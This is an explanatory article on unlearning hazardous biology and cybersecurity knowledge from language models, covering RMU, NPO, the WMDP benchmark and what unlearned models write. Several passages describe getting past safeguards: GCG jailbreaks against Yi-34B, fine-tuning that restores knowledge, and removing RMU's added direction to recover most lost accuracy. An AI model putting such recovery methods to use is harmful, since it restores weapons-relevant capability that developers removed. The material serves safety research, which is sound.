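# How language models respond to dangerous requests after hazardous knowledge has been unlearned

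## What is hazardous-knowledge unlearning, and what would count as recognising a danger?

Machine unlearning is further training that aims to remove chosen knowledge from a trained model while keeping the rest of what the model can do. The idea grew out of privacy regulations such as the European Union's GDPR, which gave people a right to demand the erasure of their data. Engineers wanted a way to honour such demands without training a whole new model. More recently, researchers have applied the same tools to large language models to remove knowledge that would help someone build a biological weapon or attack a computer system. A model trained this way will still receive dangerous requests, and it is far from obvious how it will respond. It might recognise the danger and decline, produce broken text, or give a fluent but false answer.

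One existing defence is refusal training, in which developers teach a chat model to answer dangerous requests with replies such as "I can't help with that". The knowledge stays in the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts). Users can still reach it with a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get round the refusals, or weaken the refusals with fine-tuning, which is further training on a small set of examples. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) tried a jailbreak on Yi-34B, an open chat model with 34 billion parameters. The model refused one question on biology and one on computer security. An automated attack called GCG, which searches for a string of nonsense to append to the prompt, got answers to both in under 50 steps. The same attack ran for 2,500 steps on an unlearned copy of Yi-34B and got nothing usable. The experiment was very small, with only two prompts,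 but the reasoning behind it is that a jailbreak cannot extract knowledge the model no longer has.

Li and colleagues concede that their unlearning method, which changes only three layers of the model, may obscure knowledge more than remove it, and they found that fine-tuning brings the knowledge back. They therefore argue for unlearning mainly for companies that keep the weights private and serve the model over the internet. Unlearning also has a drawback that refusal training lacks. Much of the science in question is dual-use, so a model without it is less helpful to a vaccine researcher or a network defender. Li and colleagues suggest giving the public the unlearned model and vetted professionals the original.

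### Forget sets and retain sets

A developer who wants to unlearn something needs two collections of text. The forget set holds texts whose content the model should lose, and the retain set holds texts on which it should stay unchanged. Gu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearners Can Lie*, give the general recipe:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_F}\big[\mathcal{L}_f(x,y;\theta)\big]+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_R}\big[\mathcal{L}_r(x,y;\theta)\big]$$

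Here θ is the model's weights, and $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss, which training reduces. The first term averages a forget loss over the forget set $D_F$, the second averages a retain loss over the retain set $D_R$, and λ sets how much the second term counts. Methods differ mainly in the forget loss. Some train the model to reply "I don't know", some make the forget-set text less probable, and some disrupt the model's internal representations of that text. The best-studied method, representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), is of the third kind. It pushes the model's internal activations on forget-set text towards a fixed target vector.

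For biology, Li and colleagues used research papers from PubMed, an index of biomedical literature, as the forget set. For cybersecurity, they collected passages from the code-hosting site GitHub and kept those that a language model rated at least 9 out of 10 for offensive hacking content. They also built retain sets of general biology and computing texts, but RMU worked better when the retain set was very different from the forget set, so they used Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles. That choice reduced accuracy in subjects close to the forget set. Zephyr-7B, an open chat model with 7 billion parameters, fell from 52.4% to 25.9% on virology questions from MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, which is about the level of random guessing. Its accuracy on college biology fell only from 68.1% to 63.2%.

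The forget set is made up of papers and code documents about a subject. Neither collection consists of conversations in which a user asks for something dangerous and an assistant declines. Nothing in the forget set distinguishes a dangerous request from an innocent question about the same virus, which is a reason to doubt that this kind of training teaches a model anything about danger itself.

### WMDP and its two versions

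Researchers usually check the result with the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a public benchmark of four-option multiple-choice questions. The non-profit Center for AI Safety released it in March 2024 with a consortium of academics and technical consultants. At least two experts from different organisations checked every question. The biology questions cover topics from dual-use virology to the history of bioweapons. The cybersecurity questions follow the stages of an attack, from reconnaissance to keeping control of a compromised machine, and the chemistry questions run from sourcing materials to deployment. Li and colleagues unlearned only biology and cybersecurity, because they were unsure whether removing chemistry knowledge was worth the loss of general ability.

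A public test of real weapons knowledge would also serve as a manual, so the question writers asked about precursors, neighbours and components of the dangerous facts instead. Domain experts flagged sensitive questions for removal, and outside lawyers helped check the set against United States export controls. Li and colleagues assume that a model that has lost the neighbouring facts has lost the dangerous ones too. They report some support for this assumption, since unlearning also lowered performance on a private set of more sensitive questions. They take a low score to suggest that a model lacks the knowledge to help, but they do not take a high score as proof that it is dangerous, because it may be unable to combine the facts into a plan.

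Two sets of figures for WMDP are in circulation, and they belong to two versions of the benchmark.

| | First release, March 2024 | Revision, April 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Biology questions | 1,520 | 1,273 |
| Cybersecurity questions | 2,225 | 1,987 |
| Chemistry questions | 412 | 408 |
| Total | 4,157 | 3,668 |
| Unlearning method | CUT | RMU |

The Center for AI Safety's launch post, *The WMDP Benchmark*, describes 4,157 questions and an unlearning method called CUT. The peer-reviewed *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) describes 3,668 questions and a method called RMU, and later work such as *ICCU* (2026) uses the same split. According to the project's notes, reproduced by the software index Ecosyste.ms, the maintainers revised the questions and replaced CUT with RMU on 23 April 2024. They fixed formatting faults and removed some cybersecurity questions that were too long and some biology questions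 that had too little potential for misuse. CUT had steered activations towards a "novice-like" direction, but further tests showed that the effect came from how far the activations were pushed, so a random direction worked as well. The revised paper keeps a few plots from the first release, including its test of whether fine-tuning restores the knowledge.

The model receives a question, four options and the word "Answer:". The scoring program takes whichever of A, B, C or D the model rates most likely to come next as its answer, so the model never has to write a sentence. Random guessing would score 25%. By this measure, RMU lowered Zephyr-7B's score from 63.7% to 31.2% on biology and from 44.0% to 28.2% on cybersecurity, while its overall MMLU score fell only from 58.1% to 57.1%.

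### Layers, activations and directions

To ask whether a model recognises a danger that its reply does not mention, researchers have to look inside it. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At every layer it holds a long list of numbers for each token, several thousand of them in a 7-billion-parameter model. These numbers are the activations. A layer does not write its list from scratch but adds to the list it received, and researchers call the running total the residual stream. *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (2026) describes one layer as two additions:

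$$x_{\ell}^{\text{attn}}=x_{\ell}+a_{\ell},\qquad x_{\ell+1}=x_{\ell}^{\text{attn}}+m_{\ell}$$

The list $x_\ell$ enters layer ℓ. The update $a_\ell$ comes from attention, which brings in information from other tokens, and the update $m_\ell$ comes from the MLP, which works on each token separately. The model uses the total after the last layer to compute the probability of each possible next token.

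A list of several thousand numbers is also a point in a space of several thousand dimensions, and a direction in that space can stand for a concept. To find a direction for harmfulness, researchers run many harmful and many harmless requests through the model, average the activations of each group, and subtract one average from the other. They can then measure how far a new prompt lies along the direction, or steer the model by adding a multiple of the direction to its activations and observing what it does. Steering is the stronger test because a change in behaviour shows that the direction has an effect, while a measurement may only pick up a pattern that the model never uses.

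### Subject, danger, refusal and ability

People often speak of a model "knowing" that a request is dangerous, and the word covers four separate things.

Topic detection is an internal signal that a text belongs to the forgotten subject. A question about how influenza vaccines work and a request for help making influenza deadlier should both trigger it. Harm recognition is an internal signal that a request is dangerous. The request about deadlier influenza should trigger it, as should a request for help poisoning a neighbour's dog, but the vaccine question should not. Refusal is a coherent written reply in which the model declines to help. A model has the ability to answer if it can produce the correct content. Someone who knows no chemistry can tell that a request for a nerve agent is dangerous, so a model could lose the ability to answer and still recognise the harm.

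The best evidence that harm recognition and refusal are separate inside models comes from *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025), which studied Llama 2 Chat 7B, Llama 3 Instruct 8B and Qwen2 Instruct 7B, three ordinary chat models with no unlearning. The study computed the average activations for harmful requests that the model refused and for harmless requests that it accepted. It then checked which average was closer to the activations for harmful requests that the model accepted, and did the same for harmless requests that it refused. At the last token of the user's instruction, both groups were mostly closer to the average for requests that matched them in harmfulness. A few tokens later, at the end of the formatting that follows the instruction, they were closer to the average for requests that got the same response from the model.

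Zhao and colleagues then steered the models. They added a question to harmless instructions, asking roughly whether the prompt could cause harm. The correct answer was "No". Pushing the activations along the harmfulness direction tended to change the answer to "Certainly", while pushing them along the refusal direction left it at "No", even though the same push makes a model refuse in ordinary use. They also found jailbreaks that weakened the refusal signal but left the harmfulness signal largely intact.

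Whether a model refuses is weak evidence of whether it recognises harm. An unlearned model could refuse every question that mentions a virus just by detecting the topic. It could also recognise the danger but write incoherent text instead of refusing, because unlearning has damaged later steps in its processing. An internal signal would be convincing evidence of recognition if it distinguished dangerous from harmless requests on the same subject, and if strengthening or weakening it changed the model's reply.

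### Four replies and one score

A model can respond to a dangerous request in four ways: with a refusal, degenerate output (repetitive, garbled or meaningless text), a fluent but wrong answer, or a correct answer. *Confess What You Know* (2026) shows all four using a single harmless question about an invented author, put to versions of Llama 2 Chat 7B. The model before unlearning gave the biographical fact it had memorised. One unlearned version produced repetitive text, another gave a wrong fact, and a third replied that it had no knowledge of the matter. Degenerate output can also occur on subjects well outside the one that was unlearned. In *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (2025), a model trained by gradient ascent, which makes the forget-set text less probable, repeated the word "always" even in reply to questions it should still have been able to answer.

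Researchers disagree about how a model should reply after unlearning. *TULIP* (2026) aims for a model that behaves as if it had never seen the forget set, and therefore counts refusals as a deviation, though perhaps a desirable one for safety. Gu and colleagues regard an invented answer as dishonest and want the model to admit its ignorance. The two positions are closer than they seem for hazardous knowledge, because a model that had never read a virology paper could still have had refusal training, and would then presumably still decline to help with a weapon. Gu and colleagues group "I don't know" with outright refusals, but a model that only says it doesn't know has given no sign that it noticed a danger.

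Forced-choice accuracy cannot settle any of this. Suppose a developer wants a model to forget everything about Orlen, an imaginary island, and tests it with the question "What colour is the lamp in Orlen's lighthouse?" The options are (A) red, (B) green, (C) white and (D) blue, and the right answer is green. The probabilities below are made up.

| What the model writes when free to write | A | B | C | D | Any other token | Recorded answer |
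|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The lamp is green." (original model) | 0.03 | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 | B, right |
| "I can't help with questions about Orlen." | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.95 | A, wrong |
| "lamp the lamp lamp the the" | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.88 | C, wrong |
| "The lamp is blue, so that boats can tell it from the harbour lights." | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.05 | D, wrong |

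The refusing model has put nearly all its probability in the column for any other token, which the scoring program ignores. The program records a wrong answer for all three unlearned models. If their rankings of the letters no longer depend on which answer is correct, all three will score about 25% over a few hundred questions, and nobody could tell from the scores which one refuses.

If the refusing model had put 0.02 on B and 0.01 on A, the program would have recorded a right answer, so a model can refuse every question in its replies and still score as well as the original. Gu and colleagues found something close to this with a method that trains the model to say "I don't know", which produced many refusals but left much of the target knowledge in place. Forced-choice accuracy is therefore useful evidence about whether a model can answer, but it doesn't measure how the model replies.

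Gu and colleagues tried to repair the multiple-choice test by adding a fifth option, "I don't know", and models unlearned by gradient ascent chose it often. As controls, they put an irrelevant sentence in the same slot ("I like the weather in California") and shuffled the option's position. With shuffling, the high rates dropped towards chance, so the models had been favouring a place on the list. The only way to learn how a model replies is to let it write and then read the result, but multiple-choice accuracy remains a common measure. *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026) still uses it for WMDP, on the same Zephyr-7B that Li and colleagues used in 2024.

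## What happens inside the model when a hazardous prompt arrives?

RMU trains a model to disrupt its own activations whenever a text is about the forgotten subject. The disruption begins in the early layers, well before the model produces a word. Every later step depends on the disrupted activations, including any step involved in detecting danger or refusing a request.

### The forget loss and the retain loss

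Most training adjusts a language model according to the words it predicts. RMU ignores the words and adjusts the model according to its activations at one chosen layer, ℓ. The developer first makes a frozen copy of the model, whose weights will not change, and draws a random vector **u**. Each entry of **u** is a random number between 0 and 1, and the developer rescales the whole list so that its length as a vector is 1. The same **u** serves throughout training. Li and colleagues define the forget loss as

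$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}}=\mathbb{E}_{x_f\sim D_F}\Big[\frac{1}{L_f}\sum_{t\in x_f}\lVert M_{\text{updated}}(t)-c\,\mathbf{u}\rVert_2^2\Big]$$

Here $M_{\text{updated}}(t)$ is the list of activations at layer ℓ for token $t$ in the model under training, $L_f$ is the number of tokens in the text, and $c$ is a positive number. The double bars mean vector length, so the loss is the average squared distance between the activations and the target vector $c\,\mathbf{u}$. It reaches zero only if every token of every forget-set text has the same activations.

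The retain loss compares the model with its frozen copy on retain-set text:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}=\mathbb{E}_{x_r\sim D_R}\Big[\frac{1}{L_r}\sum_{t\in x_r}\lVert M_{\text{updated}}(t)-M_{\text{frozen}}(t)\rVert_2^2\Big]$$

This loss is zero at the start, when the two models are identical, and it grows if training changes the activations on Wikipedia articles. RMU minimises the weighted sum of the two:

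$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}}+\alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}$$

Dang, Pham and colleagues (2024), in *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning*, trained Zephyr-7B this way for 500 steps, with $c$ = 6.5, α = 1,200 and ℓ = 7. With α that large, even a slight drift on Wikipedia text adds a lot to the training loss.

To remove two subjects, the developer alternates between them, with one update on biology and the next on cybersecurity. Each update changes only layers ℓ−2, ℓ−1 and ℓ, which saves memory. The layers below ℓ−2 therefore compute exactly what they did in the original model. The layers above ℓ also keep their old weights, and they aren't trained to handle the target vector. The loss doesn't include any reply, such as a refusal, an apology or nonsense, so whatever the model writes about an unlearned subject results from old layers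 processing unfamiliar activations.

The number $c$ sets the length of the target vector. Li and colleagues report that lengthening the activations in early layers makes them hard for later layers to process. One likely reason is that models like Zephyr-7B rescale the activations to a standard size before each attention or MLP step, so a very large component shrinks all the others. Dang and colleagues found that a larger $c$ lowered WMDP accuracy further but also did more damage to general knowledge.

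The right $c$ also depends on the layer. Dang and colleagues kept $c$ at 6.5 and tried RMU at each layer of Zephyr-7B from 3 to 31. It worked up to layer 10 and largely failed from layer 11 onwards. In the early layers, the activations on forget-set text started shorter than 6.5 and grew towards that length during training. In the later layers, they were already longer than 6.5, their length hardly changed, and the forget loss did not settle.

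### A worked example with two activations

Suppose a model has only two activations per token at layer ℓ, and the developer has drawn **u** = (0.6, 0.8) and chosen $c$ = 10, so the target vector is (6, 8). The forget set includes Passage A, about making a virus deadlier, and Passage B, about treating the infection it causes. Passage C is a Wikipedia article about a cathedral. Each passage is one token long, and the numbers below are made up.

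| Passage | Activations before | Activations after | Squared distance before | Squared distance after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (forget set) | (3.0, −1.0) | (6.5, 7.0) | 90 | 1.25 |
| B (forget set) | (−1.8, 2.6) | (4.9, 8.2) | 90 | 1.25 |
| C (retain set) | (−2.0, 1.0) | (−1.9, 1.0) | 0 | 0.01 |

The distance is to the target vector for A and B, and to the frozen copy's activations for C. With α = 100, the total loss falls from 90 to 1.25 + 100 × 0.01 = 2.25. A and B have roughly tripled in length, while C has barely moved.

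After training, A and B also point in nearly the same direction. Their cosine similarity, which ranges from −1 for opposite directions to 1 for identical ones, rose from −0.8 to 0.98. A later layer that used to respond differently to the two passages now gets almost the same input from both.

Some of the distinction between making a virus deadlier and treating the infection survives, though. Along the direction (0.8, −0.6), which is at right angles to **u**, A measured 3 and B measured −3 before training. They now measure 1 and −1, a third of their former size, while their component along **u** is 9.5.

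### From a "novice" to a random vector

CUT, the forerunner of RMU, pushed activations from "expert" towards "novice", whereas RMU pushes them towards a random vector. If the novice direction kept its ordinary meaning, a model trained with CUT should write like a beginner, fluently but vaguely and often wrongly. It might also keep refusing dangerous requests, because its later layers would still receive activations of a familiar kind. The later layers received nothing like RMU's random vector in their original training, so a model trained with RMU is more likely to produce garbled text than a beginner's guess, and there is no particular reason to expect it to refuse.

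CUT's effect probably never depended on what its direction meant, since a random direction worked just as well. In the jailbreak test on Yi-34B, the copy unlearned with CUT wrote gibberish under attack. This fits the same explanation but is weak evidence on its own, because the attack itself adds nonsense to the prompt.

A meaningful target can still change the model's other behaviour. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) describes a version of RMU that replaces **u** with a vector for truthfulness. This version improved the scores of Zephyr-7B and Mistral-7B on TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model repeats common misconceptions, while still unlearning the hazardous material. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) criticises RMU because a random direction gives the developer no control over meaning. Its replacement is also a random vector, made of +1s and −1s,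 but the method adds control by selecting which activations to push.

### What remains behind the disruption

In 2024, researchers looked for these effects by running the same hazardous prompts through the original Zephyr-7B and its RMU version and comparing the activations at the last token of each prompt. The two sets of activations differed dramatically from layer 8 onwards, and their length in the RMU model jumped at layer 8. This is where the loss should have its effect, because the RMU code counts layers from zero and applies the loss to the output of layer 7, which is the input to layer 8.

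When the researchers removed the added component, the model's text became mostly coherent again. The model also regained about 71% of the WMDP accuracy it had lost to unlearning in biology, and about 45% in cybersecurity. On Li and colleagues' scores for Zephyr-7B, a 71% recovery would raise biology accuracy from 31% to about 54%, compared with 64% in the original model.

One of the restored answers was fluent but false. Asked for a mutation that makes influenza resistant to a common antiviral drug, the original model named a real one, while the RMU model wrote degenerate output. With the component removed, the RMU model replied in good English that no such mutation was known. A model can therefore regain the ability to write coherently about a subject without regaining the facts.

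These results weaken some earlier evidence that RMU does more than hide knowledge superficially. Li and colleagues trained linear probes at every layer of their unlearned models. These are simple classifiers that predict the right answer from the activations, and they did only slightly better than chance. But a probe can use only the activations, which are disrupted from layer 8 upwards. Below layer 8, a probe might find little even in the original model, which may not have computed the answer by then. The 71% is better evidence about what the weights still hold, at least for biology.

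The jailbreak may also have failed for another reason. GCG chooses its nonsense string by calculating how small changes to the prompt would alter the output. Dang and colleagues point out that if the activations at layer ℓ stay close to $c\,\mathbf{u}$ whatever the prompt contains, this calculation gives a value near zero for every change, so it can't guide the search. An attack can fail for that reason even if the model still contains much of the knowledge.

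Dang and colleagues also worked out what the disruption should do to the output. Write $g$ for all the layers above ℓ, and $\mathbf{W}$ for the final step that turns activations into a score for each possible next token. If the activations on a forgotten subject are $c\,\mathbf{u}+\boldsymbol{\epsilon}$, where $\boldsymbol{\epsilon}$ is a small remainder, the scores are approximately

$$f\approx\mathbf{W}\,g(c\,\mathbf{u})+\mathbf{W}\,\nabla g(c\,\mathbf{u})^{\top}\boldsymbol{\epsilon}$$

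The term $\mathbf{W}\,g(c\,\mathbf{u})$ is the same for every prompt on the subject. The details of a prompt, including whether the request is for a vaccine or a weapon, can affect the output only through $\boldsymbol{\epsilon}$. Dang and colleagues treat $\boldsymbol{\epsilon}$ as random noise and predict that the model will be less confident in the tokens it writes. They tested this on 3,260 WMDP questions by recording the highest score at each of the first 30 tokens of the reply. The scores were generally lower in the RMU version of Zephyr-7B than in the original.

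*Forget What Comes Next* (2026) similarly describes RMU as collapsing all forget-set activations to a single point. It proves that the forget loss sets an upper limit on how strongly the activations can depend on the next word. If the loss were zero, the activations would hold no information about the next word.

In practice, training does not reduce $\boldsymbol{\epsilon}$ to noise. If it did, removing the component along **u** would leave only noise, and the model could not have gone back to writing coherent answers. In Zephyr-7B, $\boldsymbol{\epsilon}$ must hold much of what the original model computed about the prompt, as in the two-dimensional example. It may include information about harm, but accuracy on multiple-choice questions is not enough to tell.

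### Why the model has to detect the topic

RMU's two losses train the same three layers to produce a large, fixed vector on a virology paper and to keep their original output on a Wikipedia article. The same weights can do both only if the activations for the two kinds of text already differ somewhere and the large vector depends on that difference. RMU therefore cannot succeed unless the model detects the topic at or before layer ℓ.

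The disruption is selective, since a model disrupted on every prompt could not have scored so close to its original level on other tests. After RMU, Zephyr-7B's score on MT-Bench, a conversation test marked out of 10, fell only from 7.33 to 7.10. An older unlearning method that Li and colleagues tried on the same model lowered it to 1.00. Yi-34B lost 2 points on MMLU after RMU, while its WMDP biology accuracy fell from 75.3% to 30.7%.

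The released code gives a clue to where the detector comes from. An MLP contains thousands of neurons, each of which responds to a pattern in its input by adding a vector to the residual stream. RMU changes the vectors that the neurons add, but not the patterns they respond to. In the lowest of the three edited layers, the input is also unchanged, so the same neurons respond to a virology paper as in the original model. At that layer, RMU can only use distinctions that the original model already made.

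This may also explain why some of the knowledge did not return. If neurons that used to contribute facts about viruses now contribute part of the added component, removing that component would not bring the facts back. Early tests of this explanation on Zephyr-7B were inconclusive.

The model reads from left to right, and the first words of a virology paper may not reveal its subject, so detection has to happen partway through the text. *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2024) compares RMU to a step function. Once a hazardous concept appears, the activations for all the following tokens in the prompt are distorted.

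In ordinary chat models, Zhao and colleagues found harmfulness and refusal signals at or just after the end of the user's instruction, and so normally after the words that reveal the subject. If Zephyr-7B is organised in a similar way, an RMU version would have to compute both signals from distorted activations. When ℓ is 7, RMU leaves layers 0 to 4 unchanged, so any early sign of danger that the original model formed there still forms. But the layers that might turn that sign into a refusal receive it mixed with the target vector.

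RMU trains the model to detect topics and does not require it to recognise danger, so any harm recognition has to come from what the original model already had. The losses are computed the same way for passages A and B, and when Wikipedia is the retain set, training hardly ever penalises the model for disrupting harmless virology.

### Tests on other models and layers

Dang, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations*, reached a similar view by comparing unlearning with a backdoor attack, in which someone tampers with a model's training so that a chosen word or phrase triggers a chosen behaviour. In RMU, vocabulary from the forget set acts as the trigger and sets off the target vector. This can also happen by accident, as when a single virus name in an unrelated question lowers accuracy. This side effect got worse as $c$ increased. They conclude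 that current methods hide knowledge more than they erase it.

*Fantastic Directions and Where to Find Them* (duahaulaplanh, 2026), a research note that grew out of an undergraduate thesis, is the most direct study of the detector. It cites the 71% and 45% figures from Zephyr-7B and reports a similar experiment on Gemma-2-2B, an open model with 2 billion parameters. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

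| Gemma-2-2B | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 58.8 | 34.9 | 49.7 |
| After RMU | 25.6 | 26.8 | 43.4 |
| After RMU, added component removed | 50.6 | 32.2 | 47.3 |
| After RMU, random direction removed | 25.2 | 26.7 | 43.7 |

The note reports that 74.2% of the gap was recovered for biology and 65.8% for cybersecurity, although its accuracy figures give about 75% and 66%. The random-direction control shows that removing an arbitrary direction does not help. The cybersecurity result is less impressive than it looks, since the original model scored only 10 points above chance and the recovery is about 5 points. RMU also lowered this model's MMLU score by more than 6 points, and removing the component restored 4 of them. The disruption must therefore have affected some MMLU questions too, though MMLU includes virology and computer security.

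duahaulaplanh then asked what the added component is made from. A sparse autoencoder is a tool that breaks activations down into many separate features, to which researchers attach short descriptions. In the original Gemma model, the features that did most to produce this direction had no connection with biology. Their descriptions mentioned such things as memory management in C++ and statistical terms. In the RMU model they included words related to infectious diseases and terms from medical imaging. This is what one would expect if RMU connects the model's existing features for the subject to the target vector.

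duahaulaplanh also tested whether the trigger is the subject of a request or danger in general. If it were danger in general, harmful requests on other subjects should cause the same disruption. duahaulaplanh compared the original and RMU models on three collections of general harmful instructions and extracted the direction in which their activations differed. Removing that direction recovered only about 27% of the gap in both biology and cybersecurity. Adding it to the original model produced little incoherence, scoring 0.09 on the note's measure, against 0.54 for the direction from WMDP questions. Dangerous requests outside biology and cybersecurity seem to have triggered the mechanism weakly, if at all.

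The note also reports that the directions for biology and cybersecurity are very similar, with a cosine similarity above 0.8 at many layers, and interprets this as evidence of one shared mechanism. A simpler explanation for most of the similarity is that RMU draws every entry of **u** from between 0 and 1, so all its target vectors point in broadly similar directions. Two such vectors drawn independently in thousands of dimensions already have a cosine similarity of about 0.75.

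These results come from one small model, Gemma-2-2B, without chat training, and the measure of incoherence relies on labels from another language model. Of the 1,280 replies in the measure's training data, 1,016 counted as junk, largely because Gemma-2-2B struggles with many questions anyway. The feature analysis is a reason to take the topic-detection argument seriously in practice, but the two losses support it more strongly.

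The argument does not require the disruption to come early. In their 2024 paper, Dang and colleagues proposed Adaptive RMU, which replaces the fixed $c$ with a multiple of the original activations' length:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}}^{\text{adaptive}}=\mathbb{E}_{x_f\sim D_F}\big[\lVert h_{\text{updated}}(x_f)-\beta\,\lVert h_{\text{frozen}}(x_f)\rVert\,\mathbf{u}\rVert_2^2\big]$$

Here $h$ is the activations at layer ℓ, averaged over the tokens of the text, and β was 5 in the reported results. Because the target vector is now always longer than the activations it replaces, the method works at most layers. At layer 7 of Zephyr-7B, it lowered biology accuracy to 23.7%, compared with 28.8% in the paper's own run of RMU, but MMLU accuracy was slightly worse, at 55.0% compared with 56.8%. Averaged over layers 11 to 31, where RMU had mostly failed, biology accuracy was 15.6% lower than with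 RMU.

A developer can therefore choose how much normal processing happens before the disruption. If ℓ is 7, a signal of danger that forms in the middle layers has to be computed from distorted activations. If ℓ is 25, the same signal could form normally, and a refusal might already be determined before the target vector appears. WMDP accuracy could be low in either case.

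## What does the model write back?

An RMU model usually answers questions about a forgotten subject with broken text. In reply to the question about influenza and an antiviral drug, the RMU version of Zephyr-7B wrote "The", a blank line, "The" again, and then only line breaks. In the same tests, researchers asked how a compact instruction mode in ARM processors affects people who write exploits, which are programs that take advantage of software flaws. The original model began a sensible explanation. The RMU version wrote a few stray words and a number, then "The" and line breaks, and neither of its two replies contained an apology or a warning.

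Larger models break down in a similar way. In *Unlearning Isn't Invisible*, Chen, Pal and colleagues (2025) print several replies from Yi-34B after RMU. Asked about decoys in a plague attack, the model repeated fragments of the prompt, mainly "hypothetical" and "Answer". Asked why some common viruses keep circulating, it repeated "around" and "and", with dashes in between. When they asked their RMU version of Zephyr-7B about a gene therapy, it wrote a line of disconnected words and then a long run of the letter g.

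Yi-34B repeated an unusual word from the plague question, which is further evidence that some information about a prompt survives the disruption.

None of these samples shows a refusal turning into gibberish, because the original models answered all the questions, including the one about plague. The closest early comparison is Li and colleagues' jailbreak test on Yi-34B. They slightly reworded two WMDP questions so that the original model refused them, and the unlearned copy still answered those prompts with gibberish after more than seven hours of the GCG attack. The nonsense string that GCG adds to a prompt probably doesn't fully explain the gibberish, since the original model wrote readable answers with such a string attached. But one prompt per domain is only anecdotal evidence, and the unlearned model might have responded differently to a plain request without an attack.

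### Perplexity

Samples can be cherry-picked, so researchers also measure how strange the text is across many replies. The usual measure is perplexity, which records how unexpected a model finds a piece of text. For a text of $T$ tokens it is

$$\text{PPL}=\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(x_t\mid x_{<t})\Big)$$

where $p(x_t\mid x_{<t})$ is the probability the model gives to each token after reading everything before it. If a model gives the two tokens of a short text probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8, the perplexity is 4, the same as if it had given each of them 1/4. A model that rated all 32,000 tokens in Zephyr-7B's vocabulary as equally likely would score 32,000 on any text.

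*An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* applies this to answers by the original Zephyr-7B. The original model wrote 50 tokens in reply to each WMDP biology question, and the RMU version then scored that text. The RMU version's perplexity was 2,372.6, about 1,600 times the original model's perplexity on its own answers, which must therefore be about 1.5. This means the original gave a typical token of its answer a probability of about two in three, while the RMU version gave it about one in 2,400.

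Most of that difference comes from the breakdown, not from the loss of particular facts. A disrupted RMU model gives a low probability to any ordinary English sentence, true or false. When the researchers inserted stray characters into the questions to make the model less likely to detect the hazardous words, the figure fell to as little as 22. The weights had not changed, so the model could still give those answers a fairly high probability when nothing triggered the disruption.

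In the reverse measurement, the original model scored the RMU version's output, and the perplexity was only 19.1, or 70.0 with the formatting that the chat model normally expects. These scores seem low for gibberish. The likely reason is that perplexity measures how hard text is to predict, and repetitive text is easy to predict. After ten line breaks, for example, an eleventh is likely. A reply can therefore have low perplexity and still be meaningless.

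Chen and colleagues used GPT-2, an older and smaller model, to measure the perplexity of 3,000 replies by Yi-34B to WMDP questions and 3,000 to MMLU questions. The original and RMU versions had clearly different perplexity distributions on WMDP but indistinguishable ones on MMLU. These results suggest more strongly than the samples do that RMU's breakdown is mostly confined to the unlearned subjects, though GPT-2's perplexity is a coarse measure and could miss small changes.

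### Methods that make the forget-set text less probable

RMU disrupts activations, but another family of methods works on the output. Gradient difference trains the model to give forget-set text a lower probability, while ordinary training on the retain set limits the damage. Negative preference optimization (NPO) does something similar with a built-in brake. Its forget loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_f=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_F}\Big[-\frac{2}{\beta}\log\sigma\Big(-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(x)}\Big)\Big]$$

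Here $\pi_\theta(x)$ is the probability that the model being trained assigns to a text $x$, $\pi_{\text{ref}}(x)$ is the probability the original model assigns to it, σ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β is a positive constant. If $r$ is the logarithm of the ratio $\pi_\theta(x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(x)$, the slope of the loss with respect to $r$ is $2\sigma(\beta r)$. This slope measures how strongly training lowers the text's probability. At the start, $r$ is 0 and the slope is 1, the same as in plain gradient ascent. As the text becomes less probable, the slope shrinks but never reaches 0. With β = 0.1, for example, it is 0.24 when $r$ has fallen to −20.

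This loss lowers the probability of the forget-set text but doesn't determine which words become more likely instead. The model could write a refusal, a false answer or meaningless tokens, and in Chen and colleagues' samples it mostly wrote meaningless tokens. The NPO version of Zephyr-7B gave an empty reply to the gene therapy question, and it answered an unrelated economics question with "Solution: The, and, in a,". The NPO version of Yi-34B answered the question about circulating viruses with a string of placeholder tokens, which developers hold in reserve and which never appear in ordinary text. It did the same with an unrelated question about public policy, although Chen and colleagues describe the damage to Yi-34B's unrelated answers as occasional minor formatting artefacts.

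The damage also appears in larger samples. ROUGE-1 measures word overlap between two texts, from 0 to 1. Over 3,000 prompts from each benchmark, replies from the RMU version of Yi-34B scored 0.16 against the original model's replies on WMDP and 0.25 on MMLU. The NPO version scored 0.02 on both, so its replies overlapped with the original's as little on unrelated questions as on hazardous ones.

Multiple-choice scores partly conceal how badly unlearning damaged the models' writing. After unlearning with NPO, Zephyr-7B and Yi-34B wrote unusable replies to MMLU questions, but both still scored well above chance on the multiple-choice test. Zephyr-7B's score fell from 58.5% to 48.0%, and Yi-34B's fell from 72.4% to 41.5%. On WMDP cybersecurity, Zephyr-7B's score fell only from 44.4% to 37.1%.

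The two methods also have opposite effects on the model's next-token probabilities. Entropy measures how spread out these probabilities are, and it is zero when the model is certain.

| Entropy of the next token | Original | RMU | NPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B, WMDP | 1.96 | 3.88 | 0.00 |
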